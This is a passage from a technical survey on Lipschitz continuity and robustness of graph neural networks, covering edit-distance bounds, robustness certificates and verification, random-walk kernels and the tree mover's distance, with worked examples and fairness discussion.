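The alternative is to restrict the graphs. Suppose that no node has more than d neighbours and that every feature lies between −B and B. In a network with L layers of the same kind, no node's value can grow by more than a factor of 1 + d per layer. A new edge delivers one extra value to each of its two endpoints in every layer. In layer k this value is at most (1 + d)^(k−1)·B, and the remaining L − k layers multiply its effect on the total by at most (1 + d)^(L−k). Each layer therefore contributes at most 2·(1 + d)^(L−1)·B, and one added or deleted edge changes the output by at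 most

2·L·(1 + d)^(L−1)·B.

For the two joined stars, d = n + 1, L = 2 and B = 1, so the bound is 4n + 8, which is 2 more than the true change of 4n + 6.

The bound for single edits extends to longer sequences. If a sequence makes all its deletions before its insertions, no intermediate graph exceeds the degree limit, and the total change in output is at most the sum of the changes from each edit. Adding or deleting an isolated node changes the output by at most B. The formula is therefore a Lipschitz bound for all structural edits under unit costs, for graphs of any size. If the distance also counts numerical feature changes by their size, the Lipschitz constant must be at least the effect of a one-unit feature change, which can reach (1 + d)^L.

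Graph size doesn't matter here because an edit has only a local effect. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) use the fact that a changed edge can alter a node's vector in layer ℓ only if the node is within ℓ − 1 steps of one of the edge's endpoints. If node degree is capped, the number of such nodes has a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

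The bound grows quickly with depth. If B = 1 and no node has more than four neighbours, as is typical of atoms in organic molecules, the bound is 20 for two layers, 150 for three and 6,250 for five. The limit on features is necessary, as it was for changes to the graph matrix.

### Why bounded outputs always pass

Many networks end with a function that maps the output to a number between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. These networks all satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so it fails as a test in the opposite way, by ruling none of them out.

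Under unit costs, two graphs with different structures are at least one edit apart, and two numbers between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart. Hence

|f(G) − f(H)| ≤ 1 ≤ edit distance between G and H,

and f satisfies the condition with K = 1. The argument uses nothing about f. A function that returns 1 for graphs with an even number of edges and 0 for all others also passes, although every added or deleted edge reverses its answer. Similarly, squeezing the output of the two-layer sum network into this range gives it a constant of at most 1, even though message passing inside it works exactly as before.

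The condition also rules out no models when it is used to test fairness. Suppose a lender compares applicants by the unit-cost edit distance between their social networks. A model satisfies the inequality of Dwork and colleagues even if it gives one applicant a 100% chance of a loan and gives another, whose network has one more friendship, no chance. The exception is graphs with numerical features, which can be much less than 1 apart.

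The size of the constant therefore matters as well as its existence. For structural edits under unit costs, the Lipschitz constant is the largest change that any single edit can cause, provided the domain includes the intermediate graphs. A constant of 1 allows one edit to move a probability from 0 to 1. A constant of 0.1 limits each edit to 10 percentage points, so an output of 0.9 is certain to stay above a decision threshold of 0.5 after up to three edits. Changing the constant is equivalent to rescaling the distance, so whoever sets the edit costs also determines how strict the condition is.

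### Guarantees that ignore node order

Most robustness certificates for graphs count changed entries in the adjacency matrix, and that count depends on how the nodes are numbered. Renumbering can change most of the entries and leave the graph the same. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, ask what distance should replace the count. They want one that gives the same value for every renumbering, never exceeds the original count, and is otherwise as large as possible. They prove that exactly one distance meets these demands, namely the smallest count over all renumberings:

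d̂(A, A′) = minimum over P of d(A, P·A′·Pᵀ)

Here P ranges over the permutation matrices, which renumber the nodes of A′. If d counts changed edges, d̂ is edit distance for graphs with a fixed number of nodes.

Minimising over all renumberings is NP-hard, but a certificate doesn't require it. Suppose someone has proved that changing up to three edges of a graph G never alters a network's predictions, and let H be any graph within edit distance 3 of G. Some renumbering of H differs from G by at most three edges, so the proof applies to that renumbering. It also applies to H, because a message-passing network gives both versions the same predictions, rearranged to match the node numbering. Schuchardt and colleagues show that robustness under a fixed numbering and robustness under edit distance are equivalent for any model with this property, so existing certificates already hold for edit distance.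 By the same reasoning, a Lipschitz constant for the number of changed edges is also one for edit distance.

They also allow unequal costs. Their distance for graphs with yes-or-no features is

a·(features added) + b·(features removed) + p·(edges added) + q·(edges removed).

With p = 2 and q = 1, a budget of 4 allows two insertions, four deletions, or one insertion and two deletions. Earlier deterministic certificates could only set each cost to 1, which counts that kind of change, or to infinity, which forbids it. Schuchardt and colleagues extend five of these methods to arbitrary costs. This mostly requires solving a knapsack problem, in which an attacker picks the most damaging changes that fit the budget.

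Schuchardt and colleagues tested a two-layer graph convolutional network on Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. They used randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote of the model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the graph. Giving edge insertions more weight in the edit distance greatly increased the share of predictions they could certify at a given budget, while giving deletions more weight had almost no effect. Some increase is expected, because higher weights leave an attacker with fewer possible edits. From the difference between the two results, they infer that insertions are the more effective attack.

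The smoothing method may explain part of that contrast. Its random copies dropped each edge with probability 0.8 and added each possible edge with probability only 0.001, so their votes should depend little on any one existing edge. But with a deterministic certificate, which uses no random copies, the cost of insertions again had the larger effect for features.

### When one edit changes the meaning

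All these guarantees treat a few edits as a small change, but one edit can alter what a graph means. Deleting one bond can split a molecule in two, and deleting a bridge (an edge that is the only connection between two parts of a network) can cut off a whole community. The edge between the two hubs is a bridge. If the task is to predict how far a disease will spread, adding this edge doubles the number of people one case can reach, so the output ought to change a great deal, and the lack of a Lipschitz constant is not a defect in the network.

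In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) measured how often a few edits to a graph change a node's correct class. Nobody knows the correct class after an edit to a real graph, so they generated graphs of 1,000 nodes from a known random process, which let them calculate a node's most likely class before and after any edit. Each node belongs to one of two classes and has on average about three neighbours from its own class and fewer than one from the other.

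They then added a new node to the graph and connected it to more nodes of the other class. When the average features of the two classes were one standard deviation apart, adding one edge changed the most likely class for 9.1% of the new nodes. Adding three edges changed it for 46.8%, and adding two more edges than the node originally had changed it for 99.4%. A classifier that keeps its prediction when the most likely class changes is wrong, but it counts as robust under a standard robustness test.

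Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness, and they found it in every graph network they examined. With less informative features, half a standard deviation apart, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a graph convolutional network's measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% under a stronger one. Combining the network with label propagation, which spreads the known classes of training nodes along the edges, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

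These percentages depend on the random process. Gosch and colleagues couldn't measure over-robustness directly on real data, but they found that a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML typically withstood more than ten edge changes around nodes with only one neighbour. They suspect that some of its most robust predictions are over-robust. Conventional tests still have some value, because the models ranked in the same order under a strong enough attack whether or not the test took changes of meaning into account.

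A smaller Lipschitz constant therefore isn't always better. If three edits should lower a probability from 0.9 to 0.1, any network that outputs both probabilities correctly has a constant of at least 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27. But robustness and accuracy needn't conflict. Gosch and colleagues prove that, for a newly added node, the most accurate classifier is also optimally robust if it only has to be robust to edits that preserve the correct answer.

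One reply to the objection is to choose costs that suit the task. A chemist could assign a high cost to breaking a bond, or an infinite cost to forbid it, and a low cost to a measurement error in a charge. The general definition allows a separate cost for every edge, but the certificates of Schuchardt and colleagues allow only one cost for all edge insertions and one for all edge deletions, so they treat a bridge like any other edge. Even separate costs have a limit, because an edit elsewhere in the graph can change whether an edge is a bridge. And someone who understands the task must set the costs, just as someone must supply the distance between individuals in the framework of Dwork and colleagues.

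Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) give an example in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* that shows why it matters which edits are forbidden. They found that changing a single bond could make networks with mean aggregation wrongly predict a property of molecules in 12.7% of cases, but in the case they illustrate, the altered graph isn't a valid molecule. This case counts as a failure if the network must handle corrupted records, but it has no bearing on robustness if the domain contains only real molecules.

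### Checking infinitely many graphs

Testing graphs one at a time can never cover an infinite domain. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) ask whether an algorithm can cover it in some other way. They study two questions about networks with sum aggregation and ReLU. The first, output reachability, is whether at least one allowed graph leads to an output with a given property. The second, robustness in their general sense, is whether all allowed graphs lead to outputs with a given property. An algorithm for one question also answers the other, since all outputs are acceptable exactly when no unacceptable output is reachable.

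For networks that classify whole graphs, they prove that output reachability is undecidable if the graphs can be arbitrarily large and have sufficiently rich features, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every such network. Their proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. Given several pairs of words, such as (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb), the goal is to find a sequence of pairs in which the first words, joined together, spell the same text as the second words. The sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 works for these pairs because both sides spell aabbaaabb.

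Sälzer and Lange represent a solution as a graph with one chain of nodes for each side and extra edges that mark where the words begin. They construct a network that outputs 0 exactly when its input is a correct solution. An algorithm that could decide whether the network can output 0 would therefore decide whether the puzzle has a solution. A solution can be arbitrarily long, so the proof needs graphs of unlimited size.

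For networks that classify single nodes, both questions are decidable if the number of neighbours has a fixed limit. A network with k layers uses information only from nodes within k steps, and unrolling that neighbourhood into a tree of depth k doesn't change the node's output. With at most three neighbours per node and two layers, the tree has at most ten nodes, so only finitely many shapes exist. For each shape, the graph network becomes an ordinary ReLU network that takes the nodes' features as input. Algorithms for such networks can decide reachability if linear inequalities describe the allowed features and outputs. The limit on neighbours is essential because reachability becomes undecidable again if the allowed graphs must contain a node connected to all the others, since its output can depend on the whole graph.

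Neither theorem is about Lipschitz constants, and neither rules out computing a Lipschitz bound. The bound 2·L·(1 + d)^(L−1)·B covers infinitely many graphs and can be computed from just L, d and B. The proof idea also seems to work for finding the exact constant of a node classifier with limited degree and features. Only edits within reach of the node can affect its output, so one could list the finitely many pairs of neighbourhoods that are one edit apart and find the largest difference in output for each pair.

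For a graph classifier, the answer depends on the readout. If the output is a plain sum over the nodes, the effect of an edit again depends only on the part of the graph near it. If another neural network processes the sum, as in the networks of Sälzer and Lange, the effect can depend on the sum over the whole graph. Their theorems do not settle whether an algorithm can find the exact constant in that case.

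### Exact verification around one graph

The problem becomes decidable when restricted to edits of a given graph. Two verifiers from 2025 solve this restricted problem exactly, without the looseness of a Lipschitz bound. The user supplies a graph, a list of edges that an attacker may add or delete, and a limit on the number of changes. The verifier either proves that no permitted combination of changes alters the prediction or finds one that does. Lu and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete even for a fixed network.

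Liu and colleagues' verifier, GNNev, translates the network and the permitted changes into a system of constraints. It starts with the last layer and adds earlier layers one by one. If the constraints for the layers added so far have no solution, no successful attack exists and the verifier can stop. It handles networks that take sums, means or maxima over neighbours, and it covers attacks that change features as well as edges. In tests on three-layer networks that sum over neighbours, with at most two deleted edges, it settled every case within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on CiteSeer, both citation networks.

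One feature in a dataset for detecting fraudulent Amazon users is the length of the username, which a user can easily choose. GNNev found that changing this feature alone, within the range from 1 to 10, altered a mean network's prediction for 29.1% of the nodes tested.

Lu and colleagues' verifier, RobLight, uses a fast test that computes lower and upper limits for every node's values, layer by layer. If these limits are too loose to give an answer, RobLight picks one uncertain edge and repeats the test on the graph with and without it. The budget can tighten the limits. For example, if an attacker may delete only two of a node's five edges, at least three neighbours must remain, so if the features are positive, the sum over the remaining neighbours is at least the sum of the three smallest. The number of cases can still double with every uncertain edge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that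 RobLight outperforms GNNev, but RobLight can't handle changes to features.

Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features and Uncertain Graph Structure*, give up exactness to avoid this exponential growth. Their method computes a region that contains every possible output, in time polynomial in the number of uncertain features and edges. If the whole region lies within one class, the prediction is robust. If it doesn't, the prediction may still be robust, because the region can include outputs that no permitted graph produces.

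## Random-walk kernels, which compare graphs by their walks

Edit distance is NP-hard to compute, and under unit costs it gives every edge the same weight. Random-walk kernels avoid both problems by comparing the walks in two graphs. A walk is a sequence of nodes, each a neighbour of the one before, and it can repeat nodes. An edge between two hubs lies on far more walks than an edge between two otherwise isolated nodes, so adding it counts as a larger change.

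### From a kernel to a distance

A kernel is a function k(G, H) that equals the inner product φ(G)·φ(H) of two feature vectors, one for each graph. The squared Euclidean distance between the two vectors expands to

d² = k(G, G) − 2k(G, H) + k(H, H),

so three kernel values are enough to find the distance, even if the vectors are infinitely long. This d is a pseudometric, which is zero whenever two graphs have the same feature vector.

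Kriege (2022), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Walking*, defines the classical random-walk kernel through a product graph. Each node of the product graph is a pair, made of one node from G and one from H with the same label. Two pairs are neighbours if their first members are neighbours in G and their second members are neighbours in H. A walk in the product graph therefore corresponds to two walks, one in each graph, that pass through the same labels in the same order. The geometric random-walk kernel adds up these walks and gives those with i steps the weight λ^i:

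k(G, H) = Σ λ^i · (number of i-step walks in the product graph), for i = 0, 1, 2, ...

If the nodes have no labels, every i-step walk in G matches every i-step walk in H. Let w_i(G) be the number of i-step walks in G, which is the sum of all entries of A^i. The kernel then becomes

k(G, H) = Σ λ^i · w_i(G) · w_i(H).

Each term is a product of one number from each graph, a property that Vishwanathan, Borgwardt and colleagues (2008), in *Graph Kernels*, use to prove that such sums are valid kernels. The feature vector of G has the entries √(λ^i)·w_i(G), and the squared distance is

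d² = Σ λ^i · (w_i(G) − w_i(H))².

For the edge and the three-node path, λ = 0.1 gives these contributions:

| Steps i | Walks in edge | Walks in path | Contribution to d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0.01 |

The kernel values are 4.444 for the edge with itself, 11.042 for the path with itself and 6.939 for the edge with the path. The squared distance is d² = 4.444 − 13.878 + 11.042, or about 1.61, so the distance is about 1.27.

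Without labels, repeated multiplication by A produces the walk counts quickly. With labels, the direct method inverts a matrix for the whole product graph, which takes time proportional to n⁶ for two graphs of n nodes. Vishwanathan and colleagues reduced this to n³. In *Optimal Time Complexity Algorithms for Computing General Random Walk Graph Kernels*, Choromanski, Reid and colleagues estimate the kernel of sparse graphs in linear time by sampling walks. Their estimate is correct on average, but proving a Lipschitz claim about a particular pair of graphs would require a bound on the error.

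### When the distance exists

The number of i-step walks in a graph grows roughly like ρ^i, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. For the product graph, this eigenvalue is ρ(G)·ρ(H), so the series for k(G, H) converges only if λ is below 1/(ρ(G)·ρ(H)). The distance formula also contains k(G, G) and k(H, H), so λ must be below both 1/ρ(G)² and 1/ρ(H)².

For the three-node path, ρ² = 2, so any λ below 0.5 works. A star with ten leaves has ρ² = 10. With λ = 0.1, every even number of steps contributes 121 to k(G, G), so the sum is infinite. A star with n leaves needs λ < 1/n, so no single λ works for all finite graphs. A single λ does work if the number of neighbours per node is capped. For example, if each node has at most four neighbours, ρ is at most 4 and any λ below 1/16 works.

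If λ is small, the weights of longer walks shrink so fast that walks of length 1 determine almost the whole result. Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2015) call this drawback "halting" in *Halting in Random Walk Kernels*. Even in the small example, nodes and single steps account for 87% of the squared distance.

Three changes to the kernel remove the limit on graph size, and each has a drawback. The first divides the weight λ^i by i factorial. Factorials eventually outgrow any power, so the series converges for every finite graph. But distances between large graphs become enormous. With λ = 0.1, stars with 1,000 and 1,001 leaves are about 2·10²³ apart, although the one-layer sum network's outputs for them differ by only 3. Almost any network satisfies the Lipschitz inequality for such pairs.

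The second change, normalising by degree, replaces the count of each walk with its probability for a walker who picks the next neighbour at random. Any λ below 1 then works, but the kernel loses nearly all structural information when nodes have no labels. The probabilities of all i-step walks from a given node add up to 1, so the total over all starting nodes is the number of nodes. A three-node path and a triangle are therefore at distance zero. The one-layer sum network outputs 7 for the path and 9 for the triangle, so it has no Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance. Labels restore some information, because the kernel then compares how often each sequence of labels occurs.

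The third change caps the length of the walks, which makes the sum finite for any weights. Sugiyama and Borgwardt recommend using a kernel with fixed-length walks as a baseline instead of the geometric one. A cap hides any difference that appears only in longer walks. A path and a three-leaf star, for example, both have four nodes and six one-step walks, so a cap of one step puts them at distance zero. The two-layer sum network outputs 26 for the path and 28 for the star, so the cap must be at least two for this network.

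### A Lipschitz bound for linear networks

Sum networks without nonlinear steps are Lipschitz in the walk distance if every feature is 1. After one layer, each node of the example network holds 1 plus its number of neighbours, so the readout gives w₀ + w₁. Each further layer adds walks that are one step longer. With L layers the output is

f(G) = c₀·w₀(G) + c₁·w₁(G) + ... + c_L·w_L(G),

where the numbers c_i depend only on the network's weights. Adding ReLU makes no difference if the weights are non-negative, because no value ever falls below zero.

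The difference between two outputs is the sum of the terms c_i·(w_i(G) − w_i(H)). Dividing each c_i by √(λ^i), multiplying the walk difference by the same number, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(G) − f(H)| ≤ √(Σ c_i²/λ^i) · d(G, H).

This is a case of a general rule for kernels that Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*. The Lipschitz constant of a function built from a kernel's features is at most the function's norm times the Lipschitz constant of the feature map. Here the feature map's constant is 1 because d is defined as the distance between feature vectors.

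In the one-layer example c₀ = c₁ = 1, so the Lipschitz bound is √(1 + 1/λ) = √11, or about 3.32. The outputs for the edge and the path therefore differ by at most 3.32·1.27, or about 4.2. They differ by 3, so the true constant is between 3/1.27 ≈ 2.37 and 3.32. For two layers the coefficients are 1, 2 and 1, and the bound rises to √141, or about 11.9. A smaller λ allows larger graphs but weakens the bound. If the domain includes stars with up to 1,000 leaves, λ must be below 0.001, and the one-layer bound is then above 31.

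With factorial weights, the bound becomes √(Σ c_i²·i!/λ^i) and holds for all finite graphs. It is still 3.32 for one layer and is about 15.5 for two. Joining two stars with an edge rules out any constant under edit distance, but this bound still holds because the new edge creates 4n + 2 two-step walks, so the kernel distance grows with the output.

Capping the walk length tightens the result further in the one-layer example. If the kernel counts only nodes and single steps, with equal weights, the bound is √2 and the distance between the edge and the path is √5, so the output difference is at most √2 × √5, or about 3.16.

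### Graphs with equal walk counts

Nonlinear networks can respond to differences that walk counts miss. Abiad, Dawar and Zapata (2023), in *Descriptive complexity of controllable graphs*, point to two graphs that have equally many walks of every length although only one contains an isolated node. A pair of this kind is easy to check by hand:

- a ring of six nodes plus one isolated node
- a central node with three legs, each two edges long

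Both graphs have seven nodes and 12 one-step walks. In the ring, each further step doubles the number of walks, because every node has two neighbours. In the second graph, the centre has three neighbours, the middle node of each leg has two, and the end node has one. There are 6, 4 and 2 two-step walks from these nodes respectively, twice the number of one-step walks from each. The doubling continues, so both graphs have 24 two-step walks, 48 three-step walks and so on.

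The Weisfeiler–Leman test separates the two graphs in its first round, because only the first has an isolated node. A one-layer network can also separate them. If each node computes ReLU(1 − number of neighbours) and the readout adds the results, the output is 1 for the first graph and 0 for the second. The walk distance between the graphs is zero however the kernel weights walks of each length, so this network has no Lipschitz constant with respect to that distance.

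Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018), in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman*, explain the gap by counting the ways to map a small pattern into a graph so that neighbours stay neighbours. Walk counts are the counts for paths. The Weisfeiler–Leman test fails to separate two graphs exactly when they have equal counts for every tree. In the example, the counts differ for a star with three leaves, which has 48 mappings into the first graph and 54 into the second.

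Abiad and colleagues prove that two graphs have equal walk counts whenever the test can't separate them, as with the two triangles and the six-node ring. So unlike edit distance, the walk distance is always zero between unlabelled graphs that message passing can't tell apart.

If a conjecture that Abiad and colleagues cite is correct, almost every graph has walk counts that no other graph shares. But their argument concerns graphs without symmetry, and many molecules are symmetric.

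Some methods add information to the walks, for example by colouring each node by its number of neighbours and then counting the sequences of colours along walks. *Caterpillar GNN* (2025) proves that this distinguishes the same pairs of graphs as counting caterpillars, which are trees whose nodes all lie on or next to a central path. The method separates the example pair, since only one graph has a node with no neighbours. Černý (2026), in *On Numbers of Simplicial Walks and Equivalent Canonizations for Graph Recognition*, uses walks through groups of nodes, which can also detect cycles and so separate the two triangles from the ring. The resulting distance is again finer than message passing requires, and even the simplest version that detects cycles takes time proportional to n⁶.

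### Walk kernels as strong as the Weisfeiler–Leman test

Kriege found that two changes give random-walk kernels the full power of the test. The first is to group walks by the node where they start. The classical kernel pools all the walks in a graph, so it can't tell whether 12 walks are spread evenly over six starting nodes or unevenly. Grouping separates the ring from the three-legged graph, but grouping alone is still weaker than the test. Kriege shows two nodes that have the same number of walks of each length starting from them but get different colours from the test after two rounds.

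The second change is to re-encode the nodes after every step. The kernel measures the distance δ between the walks from two nodes and converts it to a similarity, exp(−α·δ²). The next step compares neighbours by this similarity instead of by their original labels. As α grows, the similarity approaches 1 for nodes with the same Weisfeiler–Leman colour and 0 for all others, which reproduces the Weisfeiler–Leman test exactly. With α = 0 and no re-encoding, all nodes count as similar, and a suitable choice of the remaining parameter recovers the classical kernel.

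On real data, most of the improvement came from grouping. Even without re-encoding, Kriege's grouped kernel separated as many graphs as the Weisfeiler–Leman kernel on all the benchmark datasets examined. On the NCI1 dataset of molecules, the classical walk kernel reached 75.4% accuracy, the grouped kernel 85.5% and the Weisfeiler–Leman kernel 85.3%. On the ENZYMES dataset, the figures were 33.9%, 54.8% and 53.8%. The classical kernel did best on MUTAG, a small set of molecules, but by less than one percentage point.

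A kernel with the full power of the test may not give a useful Lipschitz condition. In the limit of large α, the squared distance is a sum of squared differences between colour counts, so two graphs with different counts are at least 1 apart. As with edit distance, any network with outputs between 0 and 1 then has a constant of at most 1, provided it has no more layers than the kernel has rounds. A moderate α allows smaller distances between nodes with similar but unequal surroundings. Kriege's parameter search on ENZYMES usually selected α values of at most 1, but it selected them for accuracy, not for the stability of any network.

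### Distributions of sampled walks

*Learning Long Range Dependencies on Graphs via Random Walks* (Chen, Schulz and Borgwardt, 2024) replaces walk counts with a learned function of walks. Its network, NeuralWalker, samples random walks and records the features of the nodes and edges along each one, as well as which nodes on the walk are identical or adjacent. A sequence model processes these records, and message-passing layers add local information.

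Their Lipschitz theorem concerns a simplified version g that averages a function f over all random walks of a given length. If f is L-Lipschitz as a function of a walk's record, then

|g(G) − g(H)| ≤ L · W₁(walks in G, walks in H).

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. To prove the bound, we match the walks of G with those of H so that the average distance between matched records is as small as possible. The values of f on two matched walks differ by at most L times the distance between their records, and averaging over all matches gives the result.

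Because the theorem compares averages, adding a single edge between hubs has little effect. If each hub has 1,000 leaves, only about 2.5% of 50-step walks cross the new edge, so the two distributions are close.

Chen and colleagues also define a distance as the largest difference in average output over a class of functions that includes f. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 under this distance by definition, so this part of the theorem isn't independent evidence that the network is stable. They prove that the distance separates any two non-isomorphic graphs of up to n nodes if the class is rich enough and the walks have at least 4n³ steps. But the proof works only for connected graphs, because one triangle and two separate triangles produce the same distribution of walks.

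For a molecule of 23 nodes, 4n³ is 48,668 steps, while the experiments on molecules of about that size used 50. A tour of 44 steps along a spanning tree is enough to visit all 23 nodes. But this tour must turn back at dead ends, and the walks NeuralWalker samples in practice never return directly to the previous node.

The simplified version also leaves out message passing and assumes unlimited samples. The actual network samples a limited number of walks, so it can give different outputs for the same graph, and an exact Lipschitz condition can't hold for a single run. Halving the random error takes four times as many walks.

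Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on 19 benchmark datasets, where NeuralWalker improved on earlier methods by up to 13%. They also varied the number and length of the walks and checked how much the results depended on the sample. They didn't test robustness by altering graphs, estimate L, or examine whether similar people get similar predictions. They left a fuller comparison with the stability of message-passing networks to future work.

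### People whose walks look alike

A walk kernel can also compare two people in a social network by matching the walks that start from each of them. If the labels record whether someone has repaid a loan, two applicants are similar when their friends, and the friends of their friends, have similar repayment records, even if the applicants live in different cities and have no acquaintances in common. Individual fairness under this distance would require a lender to give them similar chances of getting a loan, but would allow it to treat two people with the same income differently because of their friends' repayment records.

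Using walk counts rather than probabilities can change which people are treated as similar. Suppose Ana has three friends who repaid and one who defaulted, Ben has one who repaid and three who defaulted, and Carla has 30 who repaid and 10 who defaulted. Counting one-step walks puts Ana √8 ≈ 2.8 from Ben and √810 ≈ 28.5 from Carla. Ana is therefore about ten times closer to Ben, whose friends have the opposite record, than to Carla, whose friends repaid in the same proportion as Ana's. Normalising by degree reduces the distance between Ana and Carla to zero. This loss of information about degree ruled out a Lipschitz constant for the sum network, but it may be desirable in a fairness distance if popularity is irrelevant to the decision.

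A walk distance can still reflect a protected attribute after the attribute is removed from the labels. A network that included NeuralWalker's walk layers predicted the gender of users of Pokec, a Slovak social network, with 86.5% accuracy from their profiles and connections in one of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks. If men and women tend to have different surroundings in the graph, a walk distance places them further apart, and the Lipschitz condition allows a larger difference in how they are treated.

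Dwork and colleagues require the distance to reflect similarity for the task at hand. Walks are clearly relevant to some tasks, such as estimating a person's exposure to an infection, which depends on the person's contacts and those contacts' own contacts. For a loan decision, using the kernel would require a separate argument that an applicant's friends are a legitimate reason to treat the applicant differently.

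## Tree mover's distance and what message passing sees

A walk distance can be zero between two graphs that a message-passing network separates, and then the network has no Lipschitz constant with respect to that distance. *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) avoids this by building the distance from the computation the network performs. It compares graphs through their computation trees, which branch from each node to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on.

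### Matching trees at the lowest cost

Optimal transport measures the distance between two collections by matching their items so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. For the numbers {1, 4} and {2, 6}, matching 1 with 2 and 4 with 6 gives a total of 1 + 2 = 3. The only other matching gives 5 + 2 = 7, so the optimal transport distance is 3. This is the earth mover's distance without dividing by the number of items. Chuang and Jegelka keep the total because the output of a network that aggregates by summing also depends on the number of items.

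The items here are computation trees. The depth-1 tree of a node v is just v. Depth 2 adds v's neighbours as children, depth 3 adds the neighbours of those children, and so on. A child's neighbours include its parent, so if a graph consists of one edge between a and b, the depth-3 tree of a is the chain a, b, a. After L layers, a node's vector depends only on its tree of depth L + 1.

If one collection has fewer trees than the other, Chuang and Jegelka pad it with blank trees. A blank tree is a single node whose features are all zero. The distance between two trees T and T′ is

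TD(T, T′) = ‖x − x′‖ + w · OT(subtrees of T, subtrees of T′)

Here x and x′ are the features of the two roots, w is a positive weight that can vary by level, and OT is the transport cost after padding. The cost of matching two subtrees is their tree distance, so the formula is recursive and ends at single nodes, where only the first term remains. The tree mover's distance between two graphs uses optimal transport again to match the trees of all the nodes in one graph with those in the other.

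With depth 2, node features of 1 and w = 1, the tree mover's distance between the single edge and the three-node path is 3. Both nodes of the edge and both ends of the path have a tree with one child, so these can be matched at distance 0. The path's middle node has a tree with two children, which is then matched with a blank tree. This adds 1 for the root and 1 for each child. Matching the middle tree with one of the edge's trees instead adds 1 for the extra child, and matching an end tree with the blank tree adds 2, so the total is the same.

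The one-layer sum network outputs 4 and 7 for these graphs, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 3/3 = 1. Chuang and Jegelka's theorem gives an upper bound of 1 for the same network, so the bound is tight here.

The tree mover's distance is a pseudometric because it can be zero for different graphs, such as the two triangles and the six-node ring, whose nodes all have the same tree. According to *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), it separates the same graphs as the Weisfeiler–Leman test. This holds only if every node has at least one nonzero feature, since a node with only zero features can look like padding. The ring with an isolated node and the three-legged graph, which have equal walk counts, are 4 apart at depth 2 with w = 1.

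### The theorem and its proof

Chuang and Jegelka study networks whose layers have the form

z_new(v) = φ(z(v) + sum of z(u) over all neighbours u of v).

The readout sums the final vectors and applies one more function of this kind. Each φ is a learned function, usually a small neural network, and K₁, K₂ and so on are the Lipschitz constants of these functions. For a network h with L layers, the theorem states that

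|h(G) − h(H)| ≤ K₁ · K₂ ··· K_{L+1} · TMD(G, H),

where TMD uses trees of depth L + 1 and a particular set of level weights.

The proof works backwards from the output. It first adds blank nodes so that both graphs have the same number of nodes. The blank nodes have zero vectors, so they don't change the sums in the readout. For any matching of the nodes, the two sums differ by at most the total difference between the vectors of matched nodes, and the readout function multiplies that difference by at most K_{L+1}.

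Consider one matched pair, u in G and v in H. The last layer multiplies the difference between its two inputs by at most K_L. Those inputs differ by at most the difference between the previous vectors of u and v, plus the difference between the sums over their neighbours. Padding and matching the neighbours bounds the second difference as before. This bounds the difference at layer L in terms of differences at layer L − 1, one for the pair itself and one for each matched pair of neighbours. After L such steps, only differences between the original features remain.

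The last task is to count how often each feature difference appears. A pair of tree nodes k levels below the roots appears once for every way to choose which k of the L steps move to a neighbour. These counts form a row of Pascal's triangle, which is 1, 2, 1 for two layers and 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 for four. The tree distance multiplies its weights on the way down, so each weight must be the ratio of a level's count to the count for the level above. The weights are 2 and 1/2 for two layers, and 4, 3/2, 2/3 and 1/4 for four. With these weights and the matchings that minimise the total, the total equals the right-hand side of the theorem.

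The proof works only if each φ inside the network maps zero to zero, a condition the theorem doesn't list, because blank nodes must keep their zero vectors in every layer. Suppose the layer in the small example also adds 10 to every node's value. Its Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the outputs become 24 and 37, which differ by 13 although the distance is 3. Layers of the form ReLU(W·z) satisfy the condition, but layers with a bias term generally don't.

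The theorem gives only an upper bound on output distances. In *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, Sverdlov (2026) develops a network with both upper and lower bounds.

### Why high degrees no longer rule out a constant

The product K₁ ··· K_{L+1} has no factor that depends on the graph, whereas the bound for a fixed graph contains ‖A‖^L. A node with 1,000 neighbours adds 1,000 terms to the network's sum, but it also adds 1,000 subtrees to the distance.

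Joining the hubs of two stars with n leaves each, the example that ruled out a constant under edit distance, changes the output of the two-layer sum network by 4n + 6. In the depth-3 trees, each hub gains the other hub as a child, with weight 2, and that child has n + 1 children of its own, with weight 1 each. This adds n + 3 to the distance. Each of the hub's n leaves also gains one new node two levels down, which adds n. The total for both stars is 2·(2n + 3) = 4n + 6, which equals the change in output, so a constant of 1 is enough for every n.

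Any distance that gives sum networks a Lipschitz constant on all graphs must grow in a similar way. Wittig and colleagues prove this with complete graphs. A one-layer sum network can output a node's degree. If that output is K-Lipschitz, two nodes whose degrees differ by q must be at least q/K apart. Complete graphs contain nodes of every degree, so the domain includes infinitely many inputs that are all far from one another. No finite set of training or test graphs can therefore be close to every input.

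### Is a small tree distance a small change?

Chuang and Jegelka bound the tree mover's distance for three kinds of change. If only the features of a node v change, from x to x′, the distance is at most

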